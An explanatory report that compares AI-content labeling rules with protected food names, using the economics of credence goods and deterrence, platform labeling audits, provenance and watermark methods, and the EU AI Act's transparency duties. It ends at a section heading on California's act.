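# Why AI-content labeling rules go unenforced, and what made food and origin naming rules hold

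## What a naming rule is and when it pays to break one

A naming rule sets out what people may, must or must not call a product or a piece of content. The older ones mostly concern food. European Union law reserves the name "Champagne" for sparkling wine from one region of France, and in the United States a company may sell cheese as parmesan only if it meets a federal standard. Platforms and governments have lately written similar rules requiring labels on images, video and audio made with artificial intelligence (AI). Enforcement varies widely. Italian officers have seized hundreds of tonnes of cheese over its name, while much AI-made content circulates without a label.

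On January 3, 2026, US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within 20 minutes of the announcement, a man in Spain who goes by Ian Weber had posted an AI-generated picture of the arrest on X. He had made it with a two-sentence prompt in Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, and cropped off the visible mark that identified it as AI output. Weber told the news agency AFP that he wanted to see whether an account with fewer than 78 followers could make a picture go viral (Malay Mail, 2026). The picture drew millions of views. Two days later he replied under his post that he had made it with AI, and almost nobody engaged with the reply.

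Two companies at a cheese plant in Slippery Rock, Pennsylvania, told customers that their products contained 100 percent real parmesan and romano, although they knew the cheese did not meet federal standards, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Accepts Pleas in Adulterated and Misbranded Cheese Cases*. The Press Herald described the contents as grated Swiss and mozzarella, with more wood pulp than the law allows. Both companies pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit $500,000 each. The owners of the brands on the packages had not known that the cheese failed to meet the standards.

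In both cases, the maker knew a fact that would have lowered the value of the picture or the cheese, and the people who received it could not see that fact. Outsiders needed Google's own software to establish it for the picture and a federal investigation to establish it for the cheese. But the cheese companies added a name they had no right to use, while Weber removed a label, and that difference matters a great deal for enforcement.

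### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer can judge before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which the buyer can judge only afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot verify even after using it. Car repair is the standard example, because a driver whose car runs again still cannot tell whether it needed the new part. Many naming rules govern credence goods. A shopper cannot taste whether a farmer sprayed the wheat, and a viewer may finish a video knowing no more about its origin than before.

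When buyers can't judge quality, the harm extends beyond those who get cheated. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed why with a model of used cars. In this version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car of quality x at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every sale could leave both better off. But only owners know the quality. At a price p (anything up to 2), they offer only the cars they value at p or less, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners of the better cars then withdraw them, and no cars are sold.

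Real markets seldom collapse so completely, but the effect runs in the same direction. Akerlof counted the honest business that dishonest sellers drive out as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with what buyers lose. Something similar seems to happen with images, where a real photograph loses some of its value as evidence when viewers cannot tell it from a fake. *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, from the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, notes that during the 2026 crises in Iran and Venezuela people passed off AI-made content as authentic and dismissed authentic content as fabricated.

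Akerlof listed several remedies, including guarantees, licensing and brand names. A brand gives disappointed customers "a means of retaliation", since they can stop buying it. That works for a used car, whose faults show up in time, but much less well for a credence good, because customers who never discover the fraud have no reason to stop buying. The Pennsylvania case also shows that even a brand's owner may not know what is in the package.

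Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, set out conditions under which the market itself keeps expert sellers honest. One is that either the customer can verify what the seller supplied or the seller is liable when it falls short. They found that every earlier study of credence goods had assumed one or the other, explicitly or implicitly. Their subject is repairs and medical treatment, but the condition fits naming rules well, because a name means little if nobody can check it and nobody is liable when it is false.

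### Reserved names and burdening labels

A reserved name, such as "Fiore Sardo" for a Sardinian sheep's-milk cheese, raises a product's value, and only those who meet set conditions may use it. A burdening label tends to lower a product's value, so the maker would rather leave it off. "Made with AI" is a burdening label in most settings.

Makers of Fiore Sardo must use raw milk from Sardinia. Italian inspectors and finance police suspected some producers of heating the milk first, and a laboratory in Perugia found signs that they had. Officers then seized more than 67,000 cheeses weighing over 270 tonnes, as PRP Channel reported. Seven producers contested accusations of counterfeiting a protected name. L'Unione Sarda's *Counterfeit Fiore Sardo Dop, 22 shepherds civil parties in the trial* reports that 22 shepherds who make the cheese joined the case against them. The shepherds, whose livelihoods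 were at stake, complained that counterfeits push authentic producers out of the market, which is Akerlof's argument.

The shepherds had a motive, because every false wheel competes with theirs and can damage their shared reputation. They also know how the cheese is made and who makes it. Larger groups organize the same work. oriGIn (2023) published an account in which the consortium of Parmigiano Reggiano makers prompted the German authorities to act at a trade fair, and a court officer removed the word "Parmesan" from a display. Some misuse continues despite these efforts. EUIPO's *Infringement of Protected Geographical Indications for Wine, Spirits, Agricultural Products and Foodstuffs* (2016), a study by the European Union's intellectual property office, put the infringement rate for cheeses with protected names at 10.6 percent. Buyers pay extra for such names, which attracts cheats but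 also gives the genuine makers a financial reason to watch for them.

With a burdening label, the motives are reversed. The person who uploads an AI-made video knows how it was made but has little to gain by saying so. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reports that creators who avoid AI on principle regard the badge as a "scarlet letter". Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* cites experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which emotional posts with an AI label drew less emotional engagement than identical posts with a human-made label. Billo is a vendor summarizing others' research, so this is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The company behind the generator may also know the video is AI-made, but its customers often want unmarked output. A platform earns from attention whether or not the content is real.

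The people who want the label applied are mostly viewers, fact-checkers and photographers, and they lack the facts needed to apply it. Their losses are also spread across many people, each of whom loses little. A news photographer can rarely show that a particular fake lost them a particular commission, whereas a shepherd can point to a wheel of cheese that took a sale.

Buyers can sometimes learn as much from a seller's silence as from a burdening label. If makers of good products can prove their quality cheaply, the best of them will do so, then the next best, until buyers assume that any product without proof is a poor one. Athenarium's *Cars and lemons* quotes the economist David Autor, who says this outcome differs from Akerlof's only in "whether or not there is a credible disclosure mechanism" and in what disclosure costs. Most photographs online still come with no such proof, so a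 viewer can infer very little from a missing label.

### The deterrence condition

Whether someone breaks a naming rule also depends on what happens afterwards. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as an ordinary choice: a person commits an offense if it promises more than other uses of the same time and resources. He wrote the expected utility of an offense as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

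where Y is the income from the offense, f the punishment in money, p the probability of conviction and U the value that the person puts on money. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this simplifies to Y − p × f. Adding the loss of reputation gives a condition that suits naming rules. Breaking the rule pays when

b > p × F + r

where b is the benefit over following the rule, p the chance of detection and punishment, F the penalty and r the reputation that the rule-breaker can expect to lose.

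In this invented example, a dairy can earn an extra €50,000 a year by putting a reserved name on ordinary cheese. Inspectors catch one such dairy in twenty each year and fine it €400,000, and it also loses €100,000 in later sales. With a 5 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine is €20,000 and the expected loss in sales, r, is €5,000. Cheating therefore costs the dairy €25,000 a year on average, half of what it brings in.

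| Invented case | Benefit | Chance of detection | Fine | Expected cost | Average result of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | €50,000 | 5% | €400,000 | €25,000 | gain of €25,000 |
| Detection doubles | €50,000 | 10% | €400,000 | €50,000 | zero |
| Detection quadruples | €50,000 | 20% | €400,000 | €100,000 | loss of €50,000 |
| Fine doubles | €50,000 | 5% | €800,000 | €45,000 | gain of €5,000 |
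| Benefit falls | €20,000 | 5% | €400,000 | €25,000 | loss of €5,000 |

Doubling the chance of detection does slightly more here than doubling the fine, because a dairy that is caught also loses customers. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly think a change in the probability matters more than a change in the punishment, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained it. The gain from breaking a naming rule can be large in practice. In the Fiore Sardo case, it was estimated at over €1.6 million on some 270 tonnes, or about €6 a kilogram.

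The condition multiplies the chance of detection by the penalty, so a very low value for either keeps the product small even when the other is high. An anonymous account with a few dozen followers has almost no reputation to lose, and a heavy fine has little effect if nobody can find the owner or the owner cannot pay. Detection also costs money, and in Becker's model the cost grows with both the number of offenses and the share that the authorities catch. Holding detection at 5 percent would cost much more for millions of uploads a day than for a few hundred dairies.

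Many people follow rules without making this calculation, and others break them out of ignorance. Becker allowed for this with a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to do something illegal. The condition is most useful for judging which rules people have a lasting incentive to break.

### Four ways to know that content is AI-made

Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records how it was made. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and users see it as Content Credentials. The generator writes the record, adds a checksum computed from the content and signs both. A platform can then check that the signature is valid and that the checksum still matches. A screenshot does not carry over the record. The method also depends on the generator and the platform using the same metadata fields. IPTC's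 *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Meta's generator wrote its AI signal into a different part of the file header, and that Instagram recognized some of those images while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a March 2026 audit, found that labeling depended on the generator, the uploading device and the platform.

A watermark is a signal in the content that software can detect. Weber cropped off the visible mark, but Google's invisible one, SynthID, stayed in the pixels, and AFP used it to debunk the picture. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's reverse image search flagged some versions as "made with Google AI". Watermarks can't identify content from generators that don't add them. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young et al., 2026), a Microsoft technical report, examines combinations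 of methods. Only 20 of the 60 combinations gave high confidence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. Those 20 needed either a valid C2PA record that matched the content or a watermark that pointed to such a record stored elsewhere.

Some detection software estimates from the content alone whether a machine made it. This software needs no help from the maker, but it makes mistakes in both directions. A program that wrongly flags one human-made image in a hundred will flag 10,000 in every million human-made images, and YPulse reports that platforms have put AI labels on plenty of work by people who used no AI. Detectors also commonly miss AI-made content. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors for thirteen AI companies' output, found them for six, and fooled all but one. General chatbots are no substitute. When some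 X users asked Grok, the platform's AI tool, about the Maduro picture, it answered that the picture was authentic.

Self-declaration means the uploader ticks a box to say that content is AI-made. It is by far the cheapest method, but it relies on the person with the least reason to be honest. In June 2025, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-made video of destruction in Haifa, which drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, and Meta reviewed none of the reports. The Oversight Board concluded that Meta depended too heavily on users' own disclosure and asked it to publish a clear explanation of the penalties for failing to disclose, which uploaders can hardly weigh if they don't know them.

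### Five questions to ask of any naming rule

The same five questions apply to a cheese and to a video:

1. Who gains from the rule? If genuine makers earn more when others obey it, they have a reason to enforce it themselves.
2. Who checks? It may be a public inspector, a rival, a platform or nobody in particular.
3. How does the check work? A laboratory test, a paper trail and a watermark differ in what they can catch and in how easily a cheat can get around them.
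4. Who pays for the check? Producers often pay the certification bodies that inspect them, which funds the work but gives the inspector a reason to keep the client happy.
5. Who is liable when the name is false or the label missing? In the Pennsylvania case an executive, Michelle Myrter, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor as a "responsible corporate officer", alongside the two companies. For an AI-made video the candidates are the uploader, the company behind the generator and the platform that shows it.

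## Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest: labels the platforms promised

In 2024 the companies behind the largest social platforms promised to show users which pictures and videos came from AI. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in February that people should know "when photorealistic content they're seeing has been created using AI". LinkedIn made a similar promise in May, and Google, which owns YouTube, followed in September. In the autumn of 2025 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested these promises by publishing 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Only 169, about a third, got a correct label.

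A label may be missing because the uploader broke a rule, the platform's own system failed, or the platform didn't require one. The five platforms' requirements differ considerably.

### What each platform requires

YouTube's rule is the most detailed. *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose AI use that makes a real person appear to say or do something they never did, alters footage of a real event or place, or creates a realistic scene that never happened. Creators must also disclose AI-generated music if it is the main focus of a video. Fantasy scenes, beauty filters, AI-written scripts and clones of the creator's own voice are exempt. If creators consistently fail to disclose, YouTube may manually add a label, remove the content, or suspend them from the Partner Program, through which they earn money.

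In May 2026 YouTube also began labeling videos based on its own detection software, as it announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. If a creator doesn't say whether they used AI and the software finds significant realistic AI use, a label appears below a long video or on top of a short one. In most cases the creator can remove it by answering "No" to the question about AI. The label is permanent only if the video came from YouTube's own generators, contains C2PA metadata, or was labeled after a manual review. The software therefore mainly catches people who skipped the question. Someone willing to lie can usually still remove the label, though YouTube could later act on the false answer.

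On Instagram, Facebook and Threads, Meta requires uploaders to label realistic video and audio, but not still images. When the Oversight Board ruled on the fake video of Haifa, Meta could automatically label only still images, by reading their metadata, according to the Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). It relied on uploaders to label everything else, so it had no automatic way to label a realistic video when the uploader broke the rule. A realistic picture without metadata also got no label, though its uploader had broken no rule.

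Meta says publicly that there "may be penalties", but it told the Oversight Board that it imposes them only after repeated failures, and only when a case has reached its internal policy teams. The penalties can reduce the reach of a user's posts or temporarily suspend some account features. On August 31, 2026, Instagram added a firmer sanction for AI-generated influencers who pose as real people. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) reports that Instagram stops recommending such profiles unless they carry an "AI-generated profile" label. Their owners can appeal, or get the recommendations back by adding the label.

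TikTok requires a label on realistic AI-generated content. Its *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) explains that it also reads C2PA metadata and runs its own detection models. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues collected the published policies of 40 social media platforms in spring 2025 for *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). At that time, LinkedIn and Pinterest did not ask uploaders to label AI-generated content, but labeled some of it themselves.

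| Platform | What uploaders must label | What the platform labels automatically | Stated penalty for not labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic AI video; AI music as the main focus | Output of its own tools, files with C2PA metadata, AI content its software detects | For consistent offenders: label by hand, removal, loss of earnings |
| Instagram | Realistic video and audio; profiles of AI-generated people | Still images with metadata it recognizes | After repeated failures: less reach, suspended features. For AI-generated people: no recommendations |
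| TikTok | Realistic AI images, video and audio | Output of its own tools, files with C2PA metadata, AI content its models detect | None found in 2025 |
| LinkedIn | Nothing | Files with metadata it recognizes | None found in 2025 |
| Pinterest | Nothing | Files with metadata it recognizes, AI images its software detects | None found in 2025 |

Gao and colleagues found that 18 of the 40 platforms had some policy on disclosing or labeling AI content, and 14 had rules for uploaders. Only five threatened a penalty beyond the label, and all five reserved it for repeated failures. The same platforms remove content and restrict accounts when AI is used for scams or impersonation, so they treat a missing label as much less serious. Apart from the label, the penalty F in the deterrence condition is close to zero for a first offense on all of the big platforms.

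### What the audits found

Pinterest did best in Indicator's three-week test of October 2025, labeling 55 percent of AI images. TikTok labeled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

For a second audit in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67 percent of the items Indicator posted there, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105, or 14 percent. Labeling rates had risen since October on every platform except Instagram, though from a low base.

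IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, reports that LinkedIn recognized everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognized files from OpenAI and Meta but missed Google's. Missing one generator out of three would explain each platform's score of 67 percent if Indicator posted similar numbers of files from each generator. Because each platform's misses came from a single generator, support for one more metadata format might have brought either platform close to 100 percent on this test.

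The test was also easy. The three companies all marked at least part of their output, and Indicator knew which files were AI-made. Content in ordinary use comes from many more generators and has often been passed along by several people. To find out what users see, researchers have to start from the feed or the search page and work out what is AI-made.

In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues searched TikTok and Instagram from Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025 for 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump. Two people independently judged whether each of the top 30 results contained AI-generated imagery, without seeing its labels or hashtags, and they disagreed on about 4 percent. Roughly a quarter of the TikTok results contained such imagery. Of those videos, 58 percent had no AI label in the first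 collection, and 41 percent had none in a second collection ten days later. On Instagram, the researchers found only 13 posts with AI imagery, three of which had labels. That is too few posts for a reliable rate, but the result fits what Indicator found later.

Creators applied all but one of the labels on TikTok. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025), a Delft master's thesis, found a similar pattern among 6,276 TikTok videos with AI-related hashtags, of which creators had labeled 35 percent and TikTok itself 1.5 percent. By November 2025, TikTok was reporting that its efforts had "helped label over 1.3 billion videos", but that total includes labels applied by creators. Without a count of the AI videos that went unlabeled, it also can't show how well the system works.

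### From generator to feed

An automatic label depends on a chain of steps, and the audits found failures at most of them.

1. The generator writes a mark into the file. Google and OpenAI use C2PA but follow different versions of the standard. Meta uses an older IPTC field. Some generators write nothing.
2. The mark survives until the upload. TikTok acknowledges that labels can disappear when someone edits a video or uploads it again elsewhere, and the uploading device can matter too. People who want to hide a file's origin can also remove its metadata before posting.
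3. The platform looks for the mark. Instagram seems to check the IPTC field but not C2PA, and LinkedIn does the reverse.
4. The platform shows a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a driving force behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes keep it for internal purposes.

Small losses at each step add up. If each of the four steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, only 66 percent of files would be labeled.

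Some labels that do appear are hard to see. Stanusch and colleagues found that in June 2025 Instagram's label did not show at all in a web browser, and that app users often had to tap to find it. TikTok accepted a hashtag or a line in the description as disclosure, even though viewers might have to expand the description to see it. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports over a trillion views of the AI label on Instagram during 29 days of October 2024 and just over 60 million taps or other actions on it, or roughly one action for every 17,000 views. Many viewers may have learned all they wanted from the label itself, but the low rate suggests that few would find a disclosure that appears only in a menu.

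Even a correct and visible label may be lost the first time a video is copied. Stanusch and colleagues traced a clip of a huge explosion to a YouTube channel that specializes in such videos. The creator had disclosed the use of AI in the description and hashtags, and YouTube showed a label. Someone then reposted the clip on TikTok as real footage from Iran, without any disclosure. The Haifa video also spread from TikTok to Facebook, where it appeared with the added text "Live now". Meta's software flagged that post as possible misinformation the day it appeared and queued it for outside fact-checkers, who never got to it because Meta flags far more than they can review. Weeks later, the Oversight Board still found several versions on Meta's platforms, none of them labeled.

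### Technical limits, definitions and incentives

Platforms tend to blame missing metadata for unlabeled AI content. Meta told the Oversight Board that some generators don't attach the data it needs. This is true, and it explains much of the unlabeled content in ordinary feeds, but much less of what Indicator found. LinkedIn recognized every Google and OpenAI file in the March audit, so those files carried readable marks. Instagram missed most of the same kind of content, although Meta sits on the steering committee of the C2PA coalition.

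Detection software doesn't need metadata, but at platform scale its false alarms become a serious problem. Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads a day, and 5 percent of them are AI-made. Its detector catches 90 percent of the AI-made items and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Each day the platform then applies 4.5 million correct labels and 950,000 false ones. In general, the share of labels that are false is

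(1 − s) × f / [(1 − s) × f + s × d]

where s is the share of uploads that are AI-made, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human-made uploads that it wrongly flags.

| Invented case | s | d | f | Correct labels a day | False labels a day | False share of labels | AI items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 90% | 1% | 4.5 million | 950,000 | 17% | 500,000 |
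| More cautious detector | 5% | 60% | 0.1% | 3 million | 95,000 | 3% | 2 million |
| More AI content | 25% | 90% | 1% | 22.5 million | 750,000 | 3% | 2.5 million |

The platform can make the detector more cautious, but the detector then misses four times as much AI content. If one in ten of the wrongly labeled uploaders in the first row complained, the platform would receive 95,000 appeals every day. Real volumes are similar in scale. Meta counted over 330 million labeled items on Instagram in those 29 days of 2024, so if 1 percent of those labels were wrong, 3.3 million items were falsely labeled.

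These numbers are a good reason to be careful with detectors, but not to ignore signed metadata, which doesn't involve guessing from how the content looks. The case for caution also weakens as more uploads are AI-made, because a smaller share of the detectors' flags is false. YouTube evidently accepts the errors and lets creators overrule the software. Most platforms offered no such remedy in 2025, and Gao and colleagues found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal a mistaken AI label.

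Metadata can also mislead, as Meta discovered in 2024 when its first label, "Made with AI", appeared on real photographs after very slight edits. Flattening an image in Adobe Photoshop could be enough to trigger it, according to Alphr's *Steps to Label Your Content as AI on Instagram*. Meta's system had read a signal that was really in the file, but the label's wording implied that a machine had made the picture when someone had only used a tool with AI in it. Meta changed the label to "AI info" and later moved the notice for edited content into a menu. That dealt with the photographers' complaint, but under Meta's current policy, a photograph whose metadata records an AI edit shows no label on the post itself, even if the edit changes what the picture appears to show.

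This reflects a disagreement about how much AI use should count. Only nine of the platforms that Gao and colleagues studied define AI-generated content or a related term, and the definitions differ. The definition on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, covers work in which AI did all or most of the production, while TikTok's includes anything that AI generated or modified. YouTube doesn't require creators to disclose that they narrated a video with a clone of their own voice, but Instagram apparently does, since Meta's examples of content that needs a label include a reel with a realistic AI-generated voiceover.

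The choice of definition can change the result of an audit. Kuipers checked 308 videos on YouTube and 308 on TikTok against each platform's rules. On YouTube, 105 of the 154 labeled videos did not need a label, nearly all because they were clearly unrealistic. On TikTok, Kuipers found 74 videos that lacked a required label, but 85 percent of those were also clearly unrealistic. Kuipers read TikTok's guidelines as requiring labels on such videos, but TikTok's announcement of November 2025 mentions only realistic content. If only realistic content needs a label, about 11 of the 74 count as failures. They include altered footage of real events and invented scenes with lifelike people, which the rules are meant to cover. Studies that count every unlabeled AI video as a failure can therefore overstate how often uploaders break the rules. Indicator's audits used only AI-generated images and videos,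 so a dispute over definitions cannot excuse their results.

The remaining explanation is incentives. A platform gains little from a label and may lose something by applying it, since creators complain loudly about false ones. Photographers who objected to "Made with AI" labels could point to their own pictures and say exactly what was wrong. Viewers who mistake a fake video for a real one usually don't know they have anything to complain about, so a company that responds to complaints will tend to label too little. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founded a detection company, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, said platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they had the will.

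Money may also be one reason labels are missing, although the evidence is circumstantial. The Facebook page that posted the Haifa video had 161,000 followers and was eligible to earn money through Meta's Stars program. Meta investigated the accounts behind it only after the Oversight Board asked about them, and then disabled three. Four of the 30 most-viewed TikTok videos in AI Forensics' first collection were mass-produced AI content, with 33 million to 64 million views each. None of this proves that a platform held back labels to protect its revenue, and LinkedIn and Pinterest, which also sell advertising, did much better than Instagram.

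Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record about the October audit, but they did not dispute its findings and described AI labeling as a work in progress that would improve. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond. In the Haifa case, Meta at first defended its decision not to label the video, and its policy team later concluded that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Meta replied that it had partially implemented three of the Board's recommendations and was assessing the feasibility of two more. TikTok's answer to lost metadata is an invisible watermark that, in its words, "only we can read". This should help when a marked video is reposted on TikTok, but not when it is copied to Instagram.

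### What a label costs the uploader

The evidence on whether labels drive viewers away is mixed. The Copenhagen experiments suggest that they do, at least for emotional posts. Of the experiments Kuipers reviews, some found that a label made content less credible and less engaging, one found that it aroused curiosity and increased interaction, and another found no effect on people's intention to share.

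In Kuipers's data, TikTok videos labeled by their creators had a higher median number of views than unlabeled ones. The effect was small, at 0.11 on a scale where anything below 0.1 counts as negligible. Labeled videos got negligibly fewer likes per view. Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement between labeled and unlabeled AI videos on TikTok.

The experiments are better evidence of what a label does, because participants saw the same post with different labels, while Kuipers compared different videos by different people. Creators who label may be more experienced or may make more popular kinds of video. All the videos in the sample also had AI-related hashtags, so many viewers had probably come looking for AI content. The TikTok data still show that plenty of labeled videos find an audience. YouTube says that a label alone affects neither recommendations nor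 earnings.

Both results make sense if the harm a label does to a video depends on what the video is for. A talking-cat video works just as well when viewers know a machine made it, but a fake news report loses almost all its effect. Stanusch and colleagues found an Instagram video of lifelike interviews with Iranians after an imagined fall of their government. Its description opened with "EXCLUSIVE: Interviewing Iranians", and the hashtag #ai appeared only when the viewer expanded the text. Meta's rules required a label, but the video had none. Self-declaration can therefore produce a respectable labeling rate across all AI content and still fail for the videos that are meant to deceive.

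Under YouTube's new design, realistic AI videos get a prominent label, while animated or unrealistic ones get at most a note in the expanded description. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* points out that this gives musicians a reason to choose stylized visuals. Viewers would probably benefit, since stylized videos are less likely to fool them.

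Influencers on the same platforms have long had to declare paid advertising themselves, and in the European Union the law requires it. In 2024 the European Commission and national consumer authorities published a check of 576 influencers, which found that 97 percent posted commercial content but only 20 percent systematically disclosed it as advertising. These figures aren't directly comparable with the AI audits, which count posts rather than people who disclose consistently. But they suggest that the gaps in AI labeling are not unusual. People often fail to declare things that make their posts less appealing, even when the law requires it and the platform provides a button for it.

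Instagram's rule for AI-generated influencers gives the owners of established accounts a reason to disclose that their profiles are AI-generated. Those who disclose it keep their reach. If Instagram catches an owner hiding it, the profile loses the recommendations that bring in new followers. For an account that took months to build, that loss makes disclosure the better choice if detection works reasonably well. TechRepublic notes that Instagram admits its detection can be wrong. The rule also does little about throwaway accounts, which have no audience to lose.

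## The EU AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act: legal duties without settled enforcement

Some labeling of AI-generated content became a legal duty in two large markets on August 2, 2026, when the transparency rules of the European Union's AI Act began to apply and California's AI Transparency Act took effect. A first offense under either law can bring a fine, whereas the big platforms threaten little more than a label until someone has broken their rules repeatedly.

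### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act places some duties on the companies that supply an AI system (providers) and others on the people and organizations that use one professionally (deployers).

| Duty | Who bears it | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot | Provider | Cases where this is obvious |
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format | Provider | Standard editing; output that does not substantially alter the input; lawful uses against crime |
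| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits | Deployer | Lawful uses against crime |
| Disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Deployer | A lighter duty for art, satire and fiction; none for text under human review and editorial responsibility |

The marking duty matters most for pictures and video. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the requirement that a provider's marks be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". But viewers cannot see a machine-readable mark, so a provider can comply in full and still deliver a picture with no noticeable label.

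Deployers must make the visible disclosure, but the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Weber, who posted the fake Maduro picture as a personal experiment, would probably fall outside it. So might someone who reposts another person's AI video, since reposting doesn't involve using an AI system. Article 50 also doesn't require platforms to label what their users upload. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, only lists such labels among the measures the largest platforms can take against risks to society. The disclosure duty therefore applies mainly to advertisers, publishers and other organizations that an authority can easily find, and much less to the anonymous accounts behind many fakes.

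The EU AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the term in May 2026 and final ones in July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reads the draft as covering content that looks or sounds like a real person even if nobody meant to deceive. According to a summary of the guidelines on Mondaq, small technical edits, such as fixing colors or reducing noise, normally don't create a deepfake, but altering a news image might.

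Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, gives two examples from advertising. An AI-generated picture of a product counts as a deepfake if it could mislead buyers about how the product looks. A real product shown against an AI-generated background doesn't count if the ad is unlikely to mislead buyers about the product. Cases in between will probably cause the same arguments over definitions that the platforms have had. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

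Just before the rules took effect, *As EU's AI content labeling regime kicks in* (Borak and Preiss, 2026) reported that companies feared routine AI material would fall under the same labeling system as deceptive content. It also reported that groups representing rightsholders doubted the marks would be reliable and enforceable.

A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. Providers whose systems were on the EU market before August 2, 2026, had until December 2 of that year to start marking their output. This grace period covered nearly every generator in use that summer.

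### Who enforces the rules in the EU

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that three bodies share enforcement. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. It should therefore supervise Google's and OpenAI's image generators and Meta's tools inside Instagram. National authorities supervise the rest, such as a start-up's video app built on another company's model. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises systems that EU institutions use.

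Member states had until August 2, 2025 to name their authorities, and most missed the deadline. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reported in March that eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of national contact points. In April, the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still listed eight and marked three of them as awaiting final adoption. By June 17, nine states had designated both of the authorities the Act requires, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act. Twelve had only partly done so, and six, including Austria, Belgium and Greece, had designated none.

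The June count slightly understates how ready states were to enforce labeling rules, because one of the two authorities it covers, the notifying authority, approves the bodies that assess high-risk AI systems and has no role in labeling. Spain counted as only partly ready because it lacked a notifying authority, although it already had a market surveillance authority, which investigates and fines. But Germany and France, the EU's two largest economies, were still waiting for legislation. More states may have acted since June. When the rules took effect in August, the Commission still said that effective enforcement would depend on states designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources. It can start infringement proceedings against a state that is late, but these are usually slow.

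Anyone can complain to a national authority, or to the AI Office through an online tool, but the regulator decides whether to act. Approved consumer groups have a stronger option, because EU law lets them bring collective actions in national courts over breaches of the AI Act. They would have to show that a missing mark or label had harmed consumers, which is difficult for the same reasons that make AI content a credence good.

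### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU AI Act requires providers to make their output detectable but doesn't specify how. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content supplies some of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission (2026) describes adherence as a simple way to demonstrate compliance. More than 180 organizations appeared on the first list of signatories, but according to Indicator, only 82 had signed the section on marking, in which they agreed to build a detector.

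That promise makes enforcement easier because an authority can check in minutes whether a company offers a public detector, while it would need engineers to judge whether a watermark is "robust". A company that stays outside the Code must still show by other means that its marks work, and the authority then has to evaluate that evidence.

### California's act, before and after September 30

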